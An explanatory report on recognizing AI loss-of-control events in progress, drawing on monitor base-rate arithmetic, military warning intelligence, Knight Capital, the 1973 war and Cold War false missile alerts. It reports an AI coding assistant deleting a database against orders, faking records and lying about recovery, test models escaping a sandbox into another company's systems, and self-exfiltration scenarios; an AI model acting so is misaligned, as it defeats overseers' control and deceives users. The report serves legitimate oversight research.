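# Recognizing an AI loss-of-control event while it is underway

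## What has to be recognized, and why it is hard

Loss of control is a state in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside its authorized limits and its operators cannot readily constrain or reverse what it does. A loss-of-control event is a single episode of this, which ends if people regain control. For example, an AI system might copy itself onto computers that its developer does not run, break into another organization's network, or carry on with a task after its operators have tried to stop it. Recognition is the point at which the people responsible understand that such an event is under way, and until then they can contain it only by chance.

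Researchers have paid less attention to recognizing loss of control while it is happening than to the steps before and after. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a smaller literature deals with emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts events by the containment measures that suit them but does not cover detection. For *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They concluded that laboratory evaluations help people anticipate loss of control but are "poorly suited to identifying it when it actually happens". At the time, they knew of no confirmed case on which to test their own methods. The following month, as OpenAI later reported, models it was testing escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment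 meant to keep an AI system's actions from reaching anything else) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Definitions and grades

The definition above is close to the one in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two different definitions that are influential with governments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by a large international group of experts, includes only systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

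A real incident can count as loss of control under one wording but not the other. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live production database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the deletion, and falsely told the user that nobody could restore the data. This was loss of control on a broad reading of the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not on the Safety Report's wording, because people regained control without much trouble.

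To sort out such cases, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, went through 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then placed each of the 12 by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. The result, published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is a scale with three grades:

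- **Deviation** is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain easily. The upper limit is a cost of about $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion at which the US Department of Homeland Security in 2011 began to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The deleted database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this grade. In one of them an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery drags on even after people pull the affected machines offline.
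- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and of the greatest possible severity. The remaining four scenarios, all of which end in human extinction, make up this grade.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict grades. They worry that using it more loosely would encourage people to raise alarms over minor failures and so create skepticism about serious ones.

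The scale works well for describing outcomes but is hard to use during an event, because its grades depend on total cost, which nobody knows until the event is over. In the first hour, an event that will cost $100,000 may look exactly like one that will cost $10 billion. Stix and colleagues also used a single cost figure for both severity and persistence, because the two were roughly correlated in the scenarios they plotted. Early in an event, however, persistence can be high while severity is still low. An AI system that has copied itself to a few rented servers and sits idle there has cost almost nothing, but may already be very hard to remove. Stix and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which control may be gone well before any damage appears, and they allow that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events. Anyone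 monitoring for loss of control therefore has to watch for deviations too, whatever they are called.

Barrett and colleagues note the distinction between active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss of control can have no identifiable start, as when a society becomes dependent on AI systems over years. The problem of recognizing an event in time is most acute when loss of control is active and sudden.

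The most familiar example of that kind is self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can then no longer stop the system by switching off the original. Bollinger and colleagues expect theft of weights to become less central as AI performance comes to depend more on computing power at the time of use, since an agent can do a great deal of harm through a rented connection to a model whose weights stay where they are.

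A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is well above the earlier trend. Unlike self-exfiltration, it can happen without the system doing anything forbidden. People can detect a jump only by comparing measured abilities with expected ones, and the measurements are noisy. Developers choose safeguards for a certain level of ability, so a jump can leave a system running under safeguards built for a weaker one.

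### Four moments in an event

A loss-of-control event begins at its onset, when the system starts to act outside its limits. The first visible sign is the first trace that a person could read, whether or not anyone does. Recognition comes when responsible people understand what is happening, and containment when they stop it. The time from onset to recognition is the recognition lag. Part of that lag may pass before any sign exists, and better instruments can shorten that part. The rest passes after a sign is available but before responsible people understand what is happening.

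A case from the stock market shows how far apart these moments can be. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its own trading software. The software contained no AI, but the times of events are unusually well documented in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm.

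By then the fault had existed for several days, and parts of it for years. From July 27 Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and had not tested the function again. Any order that now reached the eighth server with the switch on would set off a stream of further orders with nothing to end it.

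At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending automatic emails to a group of Knight staff that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

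Almost as soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when volumes were high. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of runaway trading, and the loss brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

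If onset means the start of the runaway trading, the first visible sign came 89 minutes before it. So the moments can occur out of the expected order, and a warning can come before the event and still go unused. Knight's staff also noticed the problem quickly, but they did not understand it. The botched repair shows that some of them were acting on a wrong explanation well after they knew that something was wrong. Even without the right explanation, they could have stopped the losses by cutting the router off from the market, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. To act in time, people must recognize that a system is out of control, but they can often find out why later.

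AI operators face a harder version of the problem. The coding assistant that deleted the database hid what it had done and misinformed its user, whereas Knight's software concealed nothing. Knight also had a limit on paper, even though the screen did not display it, but there is no such figure for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Overseers with a full view of the system may still fail to recognize an event. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists failures that include an overseer who sees the behavior accurately but has no category for that kind of harm, and one who has stopped checking because the system has always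 worked well before.

### Why most alarms are false

AI companies would struggle to treat every odd sign as an emergency because there are so many of them. The same problem makes it hard to pick out the warnings that matter, like the emails Knight's staff did not read. When a monitor watches AI systems, a hit is an alarm during a real event. A miss is an event that passes without a warning, or with a warning that nobody accepts. A false alarm is a warning when no event is happening. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often events occur among all the situations the monitor watches.

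Suppose that an event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs of an AI system, and that a monitor catches 95% of events and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. That sounds like a good monitor. In a million runs there will be 100 events, of which it catches 95 and misses 5. There will also be 999,900 normal runs, and 1% of those is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

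Someone who answers these alarms will investigate about 106 of them for every real event. The monitor is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of an event roughly 95-fold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. The size of this increase reflects the alarm's diagnosticity, which is how much more likely a sign is when the event is happening than when it is not (here 95% against 1%). But the event was so unlikely to begin with that it remains improbable even after a strong sign.

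Changing one number at a time shows where improvement would have to come from.

| Events among all runs | Events caught | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 49% |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, and so does watching only runs where trouble is more likely to begin with. Catching every event barely changes that share. Adding a second monitor of the same quality can also help. If the two make mistakes independently and people respond only when both raise an alarm, about 47% of the joint alarms are real, though the pair catches 90% of events where one monitor caught 95%. That independence is hard to achieve, because two monitors that read the same log will tend to make the same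 mistakes.

Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on how disruptive the response is. If each alarm means that an engineer spends five minutes reading a log, 106 checks for one real event is well worth the effort. If it means shutting down a service that millions of people use, nobody will do it 106 times, and many people will stop reading the alarms after the first few dozen false ones. The calculation also assumes a base rate, which nobody has measured for AI systems, and assumes that the monitor's error rates have been tested on real events, of which there have been few.

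Other professions have long had to judge rare or hidden events from poor evidence, and two of their methods apply here. One, indications and warning, comes from military intelligence, where analysts list in advance the signs that would suggest an attack (indicators) and then look for observations that match them (indications). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have adapted it to AI with seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behavior and unauthorized acquisition of resources.

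The other method is nowcasting, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many people are ill today when case reports are late and incomplete. Applied to AI, it would mean using the incidents discovered so far to estimate how many others have already begun.

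## The 1973 Yom Kippur War: signs seen and explained away

Much of the military interest in warning comes from Japan's surprise air attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941. US officials had considerable evidence that it was coming. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) traces who knew what, and separates signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger body of evidence that pointed elsewhere. Several government agencies each held some of the signals. Ordinary bureaucracy delayed some of them, secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them, and nobody at the center put them together.

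Much of the noise was also plausible. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other reports suggested that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert, and US planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

### Listing the signs in advance

Around 1948, US intelligence agencies began to list the steps that the Soviet Union would probably take before it started a war. Cynthia Grabo, an analyst who specialized in warning from 1949 until 1980, turned this practice into a textbook. Her classified *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972) came out 16 months before the Yom Kippur War, and a shorter public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, followed in 2002. The method runs roughly as follows:

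1. Analysts imagine the attack and work back to what it requires. Any army has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and issue an order. To this the analysts add what they know of the country's military doctrine and of its behavior in its last real crisis.
2. They write these steps down as indicators, as specifically as they can. "Mobilization of manpower" might become a dozen separate items. An item stays on the list even if nobody is likely to observe it, because a collector may get lucky.
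3. They give the list to the people who gather information and to those who interpret it. Ideally, somebody in each place knows exactly what to look for there. Grabo admitted that practice fell well short of this: some collectors never received the list, and for others it was one more document in the safe.
4. They learn what is normal, so that they can recognize what is not.
5. They enter every anomaly in a single chronology, under the date when it happened and not the date when the report arrived. Events that looked unrelated may then turn out to have begun in the same week.
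6. They judge the evidence as a whole, asking of each item whether it fits preparation for war, peace, or something in between.

Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95% of the time, so analysts who reported every day that all was well would nearly always be right, even with no information at all. A long record of correct reassurance is therefore very weak evidence that they would notice a change.

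For the final judgment, Grabo thought a sign mattered most if it was rare in peacetime, an idea known as diagnosticity. Armies move troops for many reasons, but they almost never place all their forces on full combat readiness unless they expect to fight. She did not trust counting signs on a checklist, because a country preparing for war will take only a fraction of the listed steps and its enemies will see only a fraction of those. The signs also do not necessarily multiply as the attack approaches, because large troop movements, the easiest preparations to see, often finish weeks earlier. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in May.

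### What Israel assumed about Egypt

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the 1967 war. It defended both with small regular forces and relied on reservists to reinforce them, which made early warning essential. The Director of Military Intelligence promised the army that he would always give enough notice of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the 1973 war, found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had built its plans on that promise and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular forces alone.

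The promise rested on a theory that Israelis called "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. If both were true, Israel could rule out war on both fronts for as long as Egypt lacked that air power. A build-up of Egyptian soldiers beside the Suez Canal did not add to Egypt's air power, so analysts who trusted the conception could watch one without changing their minds.

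The conception had some basis. Grabo judged the Israelis largely right that Egypt could not defeat them, but wrong that its forces could not even cross the canal. Their larger mistake was to assume, as US planners had in 1941, that an enemy who could not win would not fight. President Anwar Sadat had calculated that an attack could bring him the political result he wanted even if it failed militarily.

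Grabo's method only partly protects against this error. She proposed five questions for judging a possible attack: whether the country's leaders are committed to their goal, whether force could help achieve it, whether they have the military strength, whether peaceful options have run out, and whether the risk is tolerable. Egypt badly wanted Sinai back, force might help, and diplomacy had led nowhere. But Egypt looked too weak and the risk looked too high. By Grabo's rule, two negative answers make an attack much less likely, and she conceded that the rule had misled people in this case.

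### The alert of May 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel faced what looked like preparations for an Egyptian attack. The Chief of Staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, took the danger seriously, and the army went on alert at considerable expense, but no war came.

In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts reports that the Israeli command considered an attack more likely in May than it did in October. Because events seemed to have proved Elazar wrong in May, he lost credibility when he challenged intelligence officers. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them, and in October, when his concern was justified, he could not persuade his colleagues. The false alarm therefore reduced readiness by weakening the standing of the person most inclined to doubt the reassuring view.

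This evidence is fairly thin. Betts cites a personal communication from Michael Handel, a scholar of the war, and the Agranat Commission did not include the May alert among its three reasons for the intelligence failure. The Commission also held Elazar personally responsible for failing to recommend mobilization earlier, a harsher view of him than Betts's.

The May alert also may not have been a false alarm. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that a correct warning will look like a mistake if the attacker calls off the attack because the defender is ready. Even if Egypt had not planned to attack in May, one quiet month was weak evidence against Elazar's judgment, since someone who puts the chance of war at 30% expects peace seven times out of ten.

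Something similar had happened in the Netherlands in 1939 and 1940. Hans Oster, a senior German intelligence officer, told the Dutch nearly every date Hitler set for attacking them, but Hitler kept postponing. In May 1940 Oster gave them a week's notice of the actual date. Grabo recounts that the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert. Oster's earlier reports had been accurate when he made them, but they must have looked to the Dutch like a series of errors.

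### October 1 to 6, 1973

In the days before October 6, Egypt and Syria massed forces along their front lines. The Agranat Commission found the deployment unprecedented in its size and in the way the forces faced the front. Israeli military intelligence also received many warning reports, but it interpreted the Egyptian build-up as an exercise involving several branches of the armed forces and the Syrian one as defensive.

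The exercise was a good cover story because Egypt had held similar ones before. But an analyst who had recorded the size of those earlier exercises could have asked why this one was so much larger, which is the reason to learn what is normal. Israeli analysts instead took the earlier exercises as proof that this was another of the same kind. Grabo had noticed the same habit elsewhere, writing that analysts tend to dismiss even a partial mobilization as an exercise when relations between two countries seem calm.

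The conception also affected how hard Military Intelligence looked for evidence. Its director, Major General Eliyahu Zeira, had further means of gathering information that might have revealed something important, but he did not use them, out of what the Commission called exaggerated caution. People who already have an explanation see little reason to look for more evidence, so they are less likely to discover that the explanation is wrong.

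Meanwhile, Soviet transport aircraft were flying to the region. According to an October 6 US intelligence briefing for President Nixon, reproduced in Ynetnews' *Kissinger's message*, most of the flights were probably evacuating the families of Soviet personnel from Egypt and Syria. Governments do not usually send families home because of a training maneuver, so the evacuation was much harder to explain as a response to an exercise. But a reassuring explanation was still possible. On October 5, according to US officials, Israel considered Egypt's maneuvers normal and Syria's deployment defensive, and saw the main danger as a chain of reactions leading to a war nobody wanted. A Soviet government that feared such an accident might also have flown families out.

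Each sign thus had an innocent explanation. Grabo thought that when there are too many facts to ignore, the favored way of undermining a warning is to find some other reason for each one and so destroy the case "thread by thread". A calculation shows why this works. Suppose an analyst starts by putting the chance of war at 1 in 100, then sees three signs, each four times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. Any one of them raises the chance to only about 4%, but together they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, from 1:99 to 64:99, a chance of about 39%. An analyst who explains away each sign and returns to 1 in 100 before considering the next will never get above about 4%.

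These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the signs are independent. If one innocent cause, such as a general fear of an Israeli attack, could have produced all three, together they are weaker evidence of war. An analyst attached enough to the conception to put the initial chance of war at 1 in 10,000 would raise it to only 0.6% after seeing the same three signs.

On the morning of Friday, October 5, the intelligence branch began to lose confidence in its view, but its summary still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low".

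That night a warning from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser, finally changed minds. He met the head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad in London and told him that war would begin the next day. Historians still disagree about whether Marwan worked only for Israel or also for Egypt. At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, October 6, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Zeira reported that Egypt and Syria would attack at 6 p.m., but they attacked at about 2 p.m.

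Israel therefore believed it had thirteen and a half hours but had only nine and a half. The army lost more time even after its leaders had recognized what was happening. Prime Minister Golda Meir ordered a full mobilization of the reserves that morning, but it was hasty and departed from the army's own timetables. On the canal front, the regular armored forces were not in their planned defensive positions when the attack came, partly because commanders had received no clear instructions.

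### Who was responsible

The Agranat Commission blamed the intelligence branch above all. Its interim report of April 1974 recommended dismissing four intelligence officers and ending Elazar's term as Chief of Staff. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* lists the four officers as Zeira, his deputy Arye Shalev, the head of the Egyptian department and the chief intelligence officer of the Southern Command. The Commission found that the Defense Minister, Moshe Dayan, had no duty to go beyond the precautions his military advisers recommended, and it praised Meir's decision to mobilize.

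Many people rejected this division of blame, and JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* reported the criticism soon afterward. Zeira accepted a share of the responsibility but called the political leadership "an active partner in the misjudgment", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. A later critique, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, faults the Commission for leaving out diplomacy and strategy, including Meir's secret contacts with the Nixon administration.

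The dispute affects which lessons to draw from the case. Better analysis might have prevented the surprise if a rigid theory inside one department caused it, but a better estimate might have changed little if political leaders had their own reasons to avoid mobilizing. The Commission itself mentioned "weighty political considerations" against mobilizing even on the Saturday morning, when Israel's leaders already expected war within hours. The records may not settle the matter soon, because most of the Israeli documents were still closed to researchers when a CIA (2012) essay described them.

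### Whether better institutions can prevent such failures

The Agranat Commission thought institutional change was part of the remedy. The army's intelligence branch was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, and the Chief of Staff, the ministers and the Prime Minister received no other judgment. The problem at Pearl Harbor was almost the opposite, because the evidence there was scattered among agencies. In Israel the same few people had most of the evidence, and nobody was assigned to give the government a second opinion on it.

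Betts doubted that reorganization could solve the problem. He argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, people are of two minds about it, and reforms decay once the last disaster fades from memory. In his view, the major failures come mainly from leaders who dismiss correct estimates, and less from analysts who miss the data. He also thought most proposed cures create new problems. For instance, giving several advisers equal resources to argue their cases strengthens mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and leaves a non-expert leader to choose between them.

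In October 1973, officials disregarded raw warning signs because the signs contradicted finished assessments. But before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a US Senate committee that Betts cites, US decision makers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected the finished assessments. A rule to trust raw signs more would have helped in 1973 and done harm in 1974.

The US record in 1973 also suggests that more agencies would not have been enough. Betts noted that the United States already had close equivalents of the bodies Shlaim proposed for Israeli intelligence, such as an intelligence office in the foreign ministry and a strong civilian agency. Yet US analysts also concluded there would be no attack. A US review that December called their conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

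Accounts published by the CIA differ on how US analysts went wrong. According to the overview of its document collection, *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they failed to explore whether leaders might risk defeat for political ends. Penney, a CIA historian writing in the same collection, finds that analysts did consider a war that Sadat knew he would lose, but judged that it would not happen. If Penney is right, considering the correct hypothesis was not enough to prevent the error. In either case, the Americans shared the Israelis' belief that military weakness would deter Egypt. Agencies that share an assumption are likely to make the same mistake, as are two monitors that read the same log.

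Those who think that failures can become rarer hope to improve how analysts reason. Grabo wanted analysts to test every piece of evidence against several explanations, including unpopular ones, and wanted someone to make sure they did so in a crisis, when time is short. *Anticipating Surprise* cites two works in support. Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli intelligence analyst, reexamined the information available before the 1973 attack and showed how analysts might have searched it for facts that contradicted their theory. In an experiment with two historical scenarios, Robert Folker (2000) found that training in the formal comparison of hypotheses gave analysts an advantage. Both works are encouraging, but Ben-Israel was writing with hindsight and Folker's participants were not in a real crisis.

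Davis (2003), a researcher at the CIA's center for intelligence analysis, likewise treated warning as a skill that analysts can keep improving. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings range in degree from complete success to complete failure. On that scale, the Israeli warning of October 6 was poor, but it started mobilization before the first shots. Better institutions might produce such a warning a day earlier, which would have helped the troops on the canal a great deal.

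The two sides are closer than the word "inevitable" suggests. Good practice can reduce the number of surprise attacks that succeed, even if some always will. Grabo herself expected analysts to be surprised again. According to CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts asked policymakers in a later book to set priorities and to accept an occasional disaster. The two sides disagree about how much improvement is possible, which is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that good warning prevented. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) finds scholars still working on Betts's paradox that accurate signals are always present before major failures but don't prevent them.

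Wohlstetter had already suggested a way to depend less on the answer. The Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence* quotes her as writing that, because the signs of an attack will almost always be ambiguous, governments should arrange in advance actions that are "right and feasible in response to ambiguous signals", including signals that may prove false. The Agranat Commission applied much the same standard to Elazar, holding that he should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of that week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Meeting that standard would have required Israel to pay for more alerts like the one in May and to keep listening to the officer who had called for them.

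## False missile alerts, 1979 to 1983: what a false alarm costs

Whether a country should accept more alerts like Israel's in May 1973 depends partly on the consequences of a false one. Cold War missile warning systems provide useful evidence because they produced many false alarms, their operators had only minutes to judge each one, and the American operators left detailed records.

By the late 1970s the United States had infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), calls this pairing a critical feature of the design. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so something that causes an error in one will usually not cause an error in the other. The data went to the North American Aerospace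 Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, whose computers processed them and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command center, its backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one of the radars also sent their data directly to all four posts.

When the data looked threatening, officers at the four posts held a conference call, which they could escalate through three levels. Duty officers ran the first, a missile display conference. The second, a threat assessment conference, added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order steps to protect US forces. The third, a missile attack conference, brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, none of which was an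 attack. In the same period, there were four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

### November 9, 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Early that morning, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Jimmy Carter a report on the alarm, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The report mentions more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, which may have been among the 1,400.

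The apparent attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test software had moved to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

According to Brown, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The satellites and radars showed none of the launches on NORAD's display. They were also working normally, which matters because a broken sensor would have shown nothing either. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

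By then ten fighter jets had taken off, along with the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown wrote that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews did go on higher alert and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's report is the better evidence because he wrote it in the month of the false alarm, but he had reason to reassure the president.

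### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. In less than two minutes, the Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false display. After 12 minutes, a Pentagon screen showed 200, and shortly afterward 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

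Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, puts the time it took to recognize the error at two to three minutes.

The alert nevertheless lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But standing procedures also required the Pacific Command to prepare its own airborne command post for takeoff when he called one. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

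The cause was a failed 46-cent chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. It was in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, which NORAD's own screens did not display, so staff there could not see the false numbers they were sending.

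The same fault had shown thousands of missiles for six seconds on May 28, too briefly for anyone to act. After June 3, engineers installed a program to detect it. On June 6, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The program did not detect it, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the command ended the alert after 17 minutes.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, recounts that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive places these calls in November 1979, and Kimball (2019) places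 them on June 3, 1980. The rise from 250 to 2,200 resembles the June display more closely.

### September 26, 1983: Stanislav Petrov

The Soviet alarm of 1983 is less well documented, and much of what we know comes from interviews that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov gave years later. Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new satellite early-warning system. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

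Petrov had fewer ways to check the alert than the Americans had. Ground radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first. He reasoned that a US first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Within minutes he reported a false alarm to his superiors, although he later put the odds that it was one at about even. He became sure only about 20 minutes later, when no missiles had arrived. As far as is known, Soviet forces had taken no action by then. The usual explanation is that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rockets.

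Petrov was right, but his main argument was weaker evidence than a working radar showing no missiles. His argument depended on an assumption about how the United States would attack, much as Israeli analysts had depended on one about Egypt. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry that the American officers, who had done well to dismiss erroneous data, might have struggled if a real attack had followed it.

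### When an alarm justifies action

A simple rule shows how likely an alarm has to be before people should act on it. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. Let *C* be the cost of acting, which people pay whether the alarm is real or not, and let *B* be the loss that acting averts if it is real. Over many such alarms, acting averts an average loss of *p* × *B* each time and costs *C* each time. It is worthwhile when

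*p* × *B* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*.

Suppose that pausing an AI run costs $1 million and would avert $200 million of damage in a real loss-of-control event. The threshold for pausing is then 1/200, or 0.5%. In the earlier base-rate calculation, only 0.9% of the monitor's alarms were real, but that is above the threshold, so its operators should pause the run on every alarm. They would pause about 106 times for each real event, spending $106 million to avert $200 million of damage.

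The result changes with the response and its timing, as these invented figures show.

| Response to an alarm that is real 0.9% of the time | *C* | *B* | Threshold | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run at once | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% | Yes |
| Pause the run when half the damage is done | $1 million | $100 million | 1% | No |
| Destroy the system permanently | $150 million | $200 million | 75% | No |

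Delay raises the threshold because less damage is left to avert. Waiting for better evidence helps operators only if the evidence improves faster than the avoidable damage shrinks. *B* differs by only a factor of two between the first two rows, and nobody can estimate the damage from an AI event that precisely. The rule is therefore most useful when the probability is far from the threshold.

Destroying the system fails the test because it is irreversible. The operators would lose $150 million even if they learned ten minutes later that the alarm was false. A pause loses little because they can restart the run once they know the alarm was false, and it gives them time to check. If a second, independent monitor of the same quality also raised an alarm, the probability of a real loss of control would rise to about 47%, which is far more than a pause requires but still too low to justify destroying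 the system.

The Strategic Air Command's practice fits the rule. Starting bomber engines did little harm, while bombers still on the ground in a real attack would have been lost. Brown told Carter that in the 1950s and 1960s the United States had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Better warning had allowed it to keep them on the ground, but their crews then had to respond to any sign of a missile attack, "however unlikely".

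Launching nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war, so *C* was about as large as it could be. Even if the alarm was real, launching would not stop the missiles already in flight. If *C* is as large as *B*, the threshold is 100%, which no alarm can exceed. Those who want the option of launching on warning put *B* higher, because a Soviet or Russian attack could destroy US land-based missiles before they left the ground. Wright answers that hundreds of warheads on submarines would survive such an attack, so a quick launch would save little that mattered.

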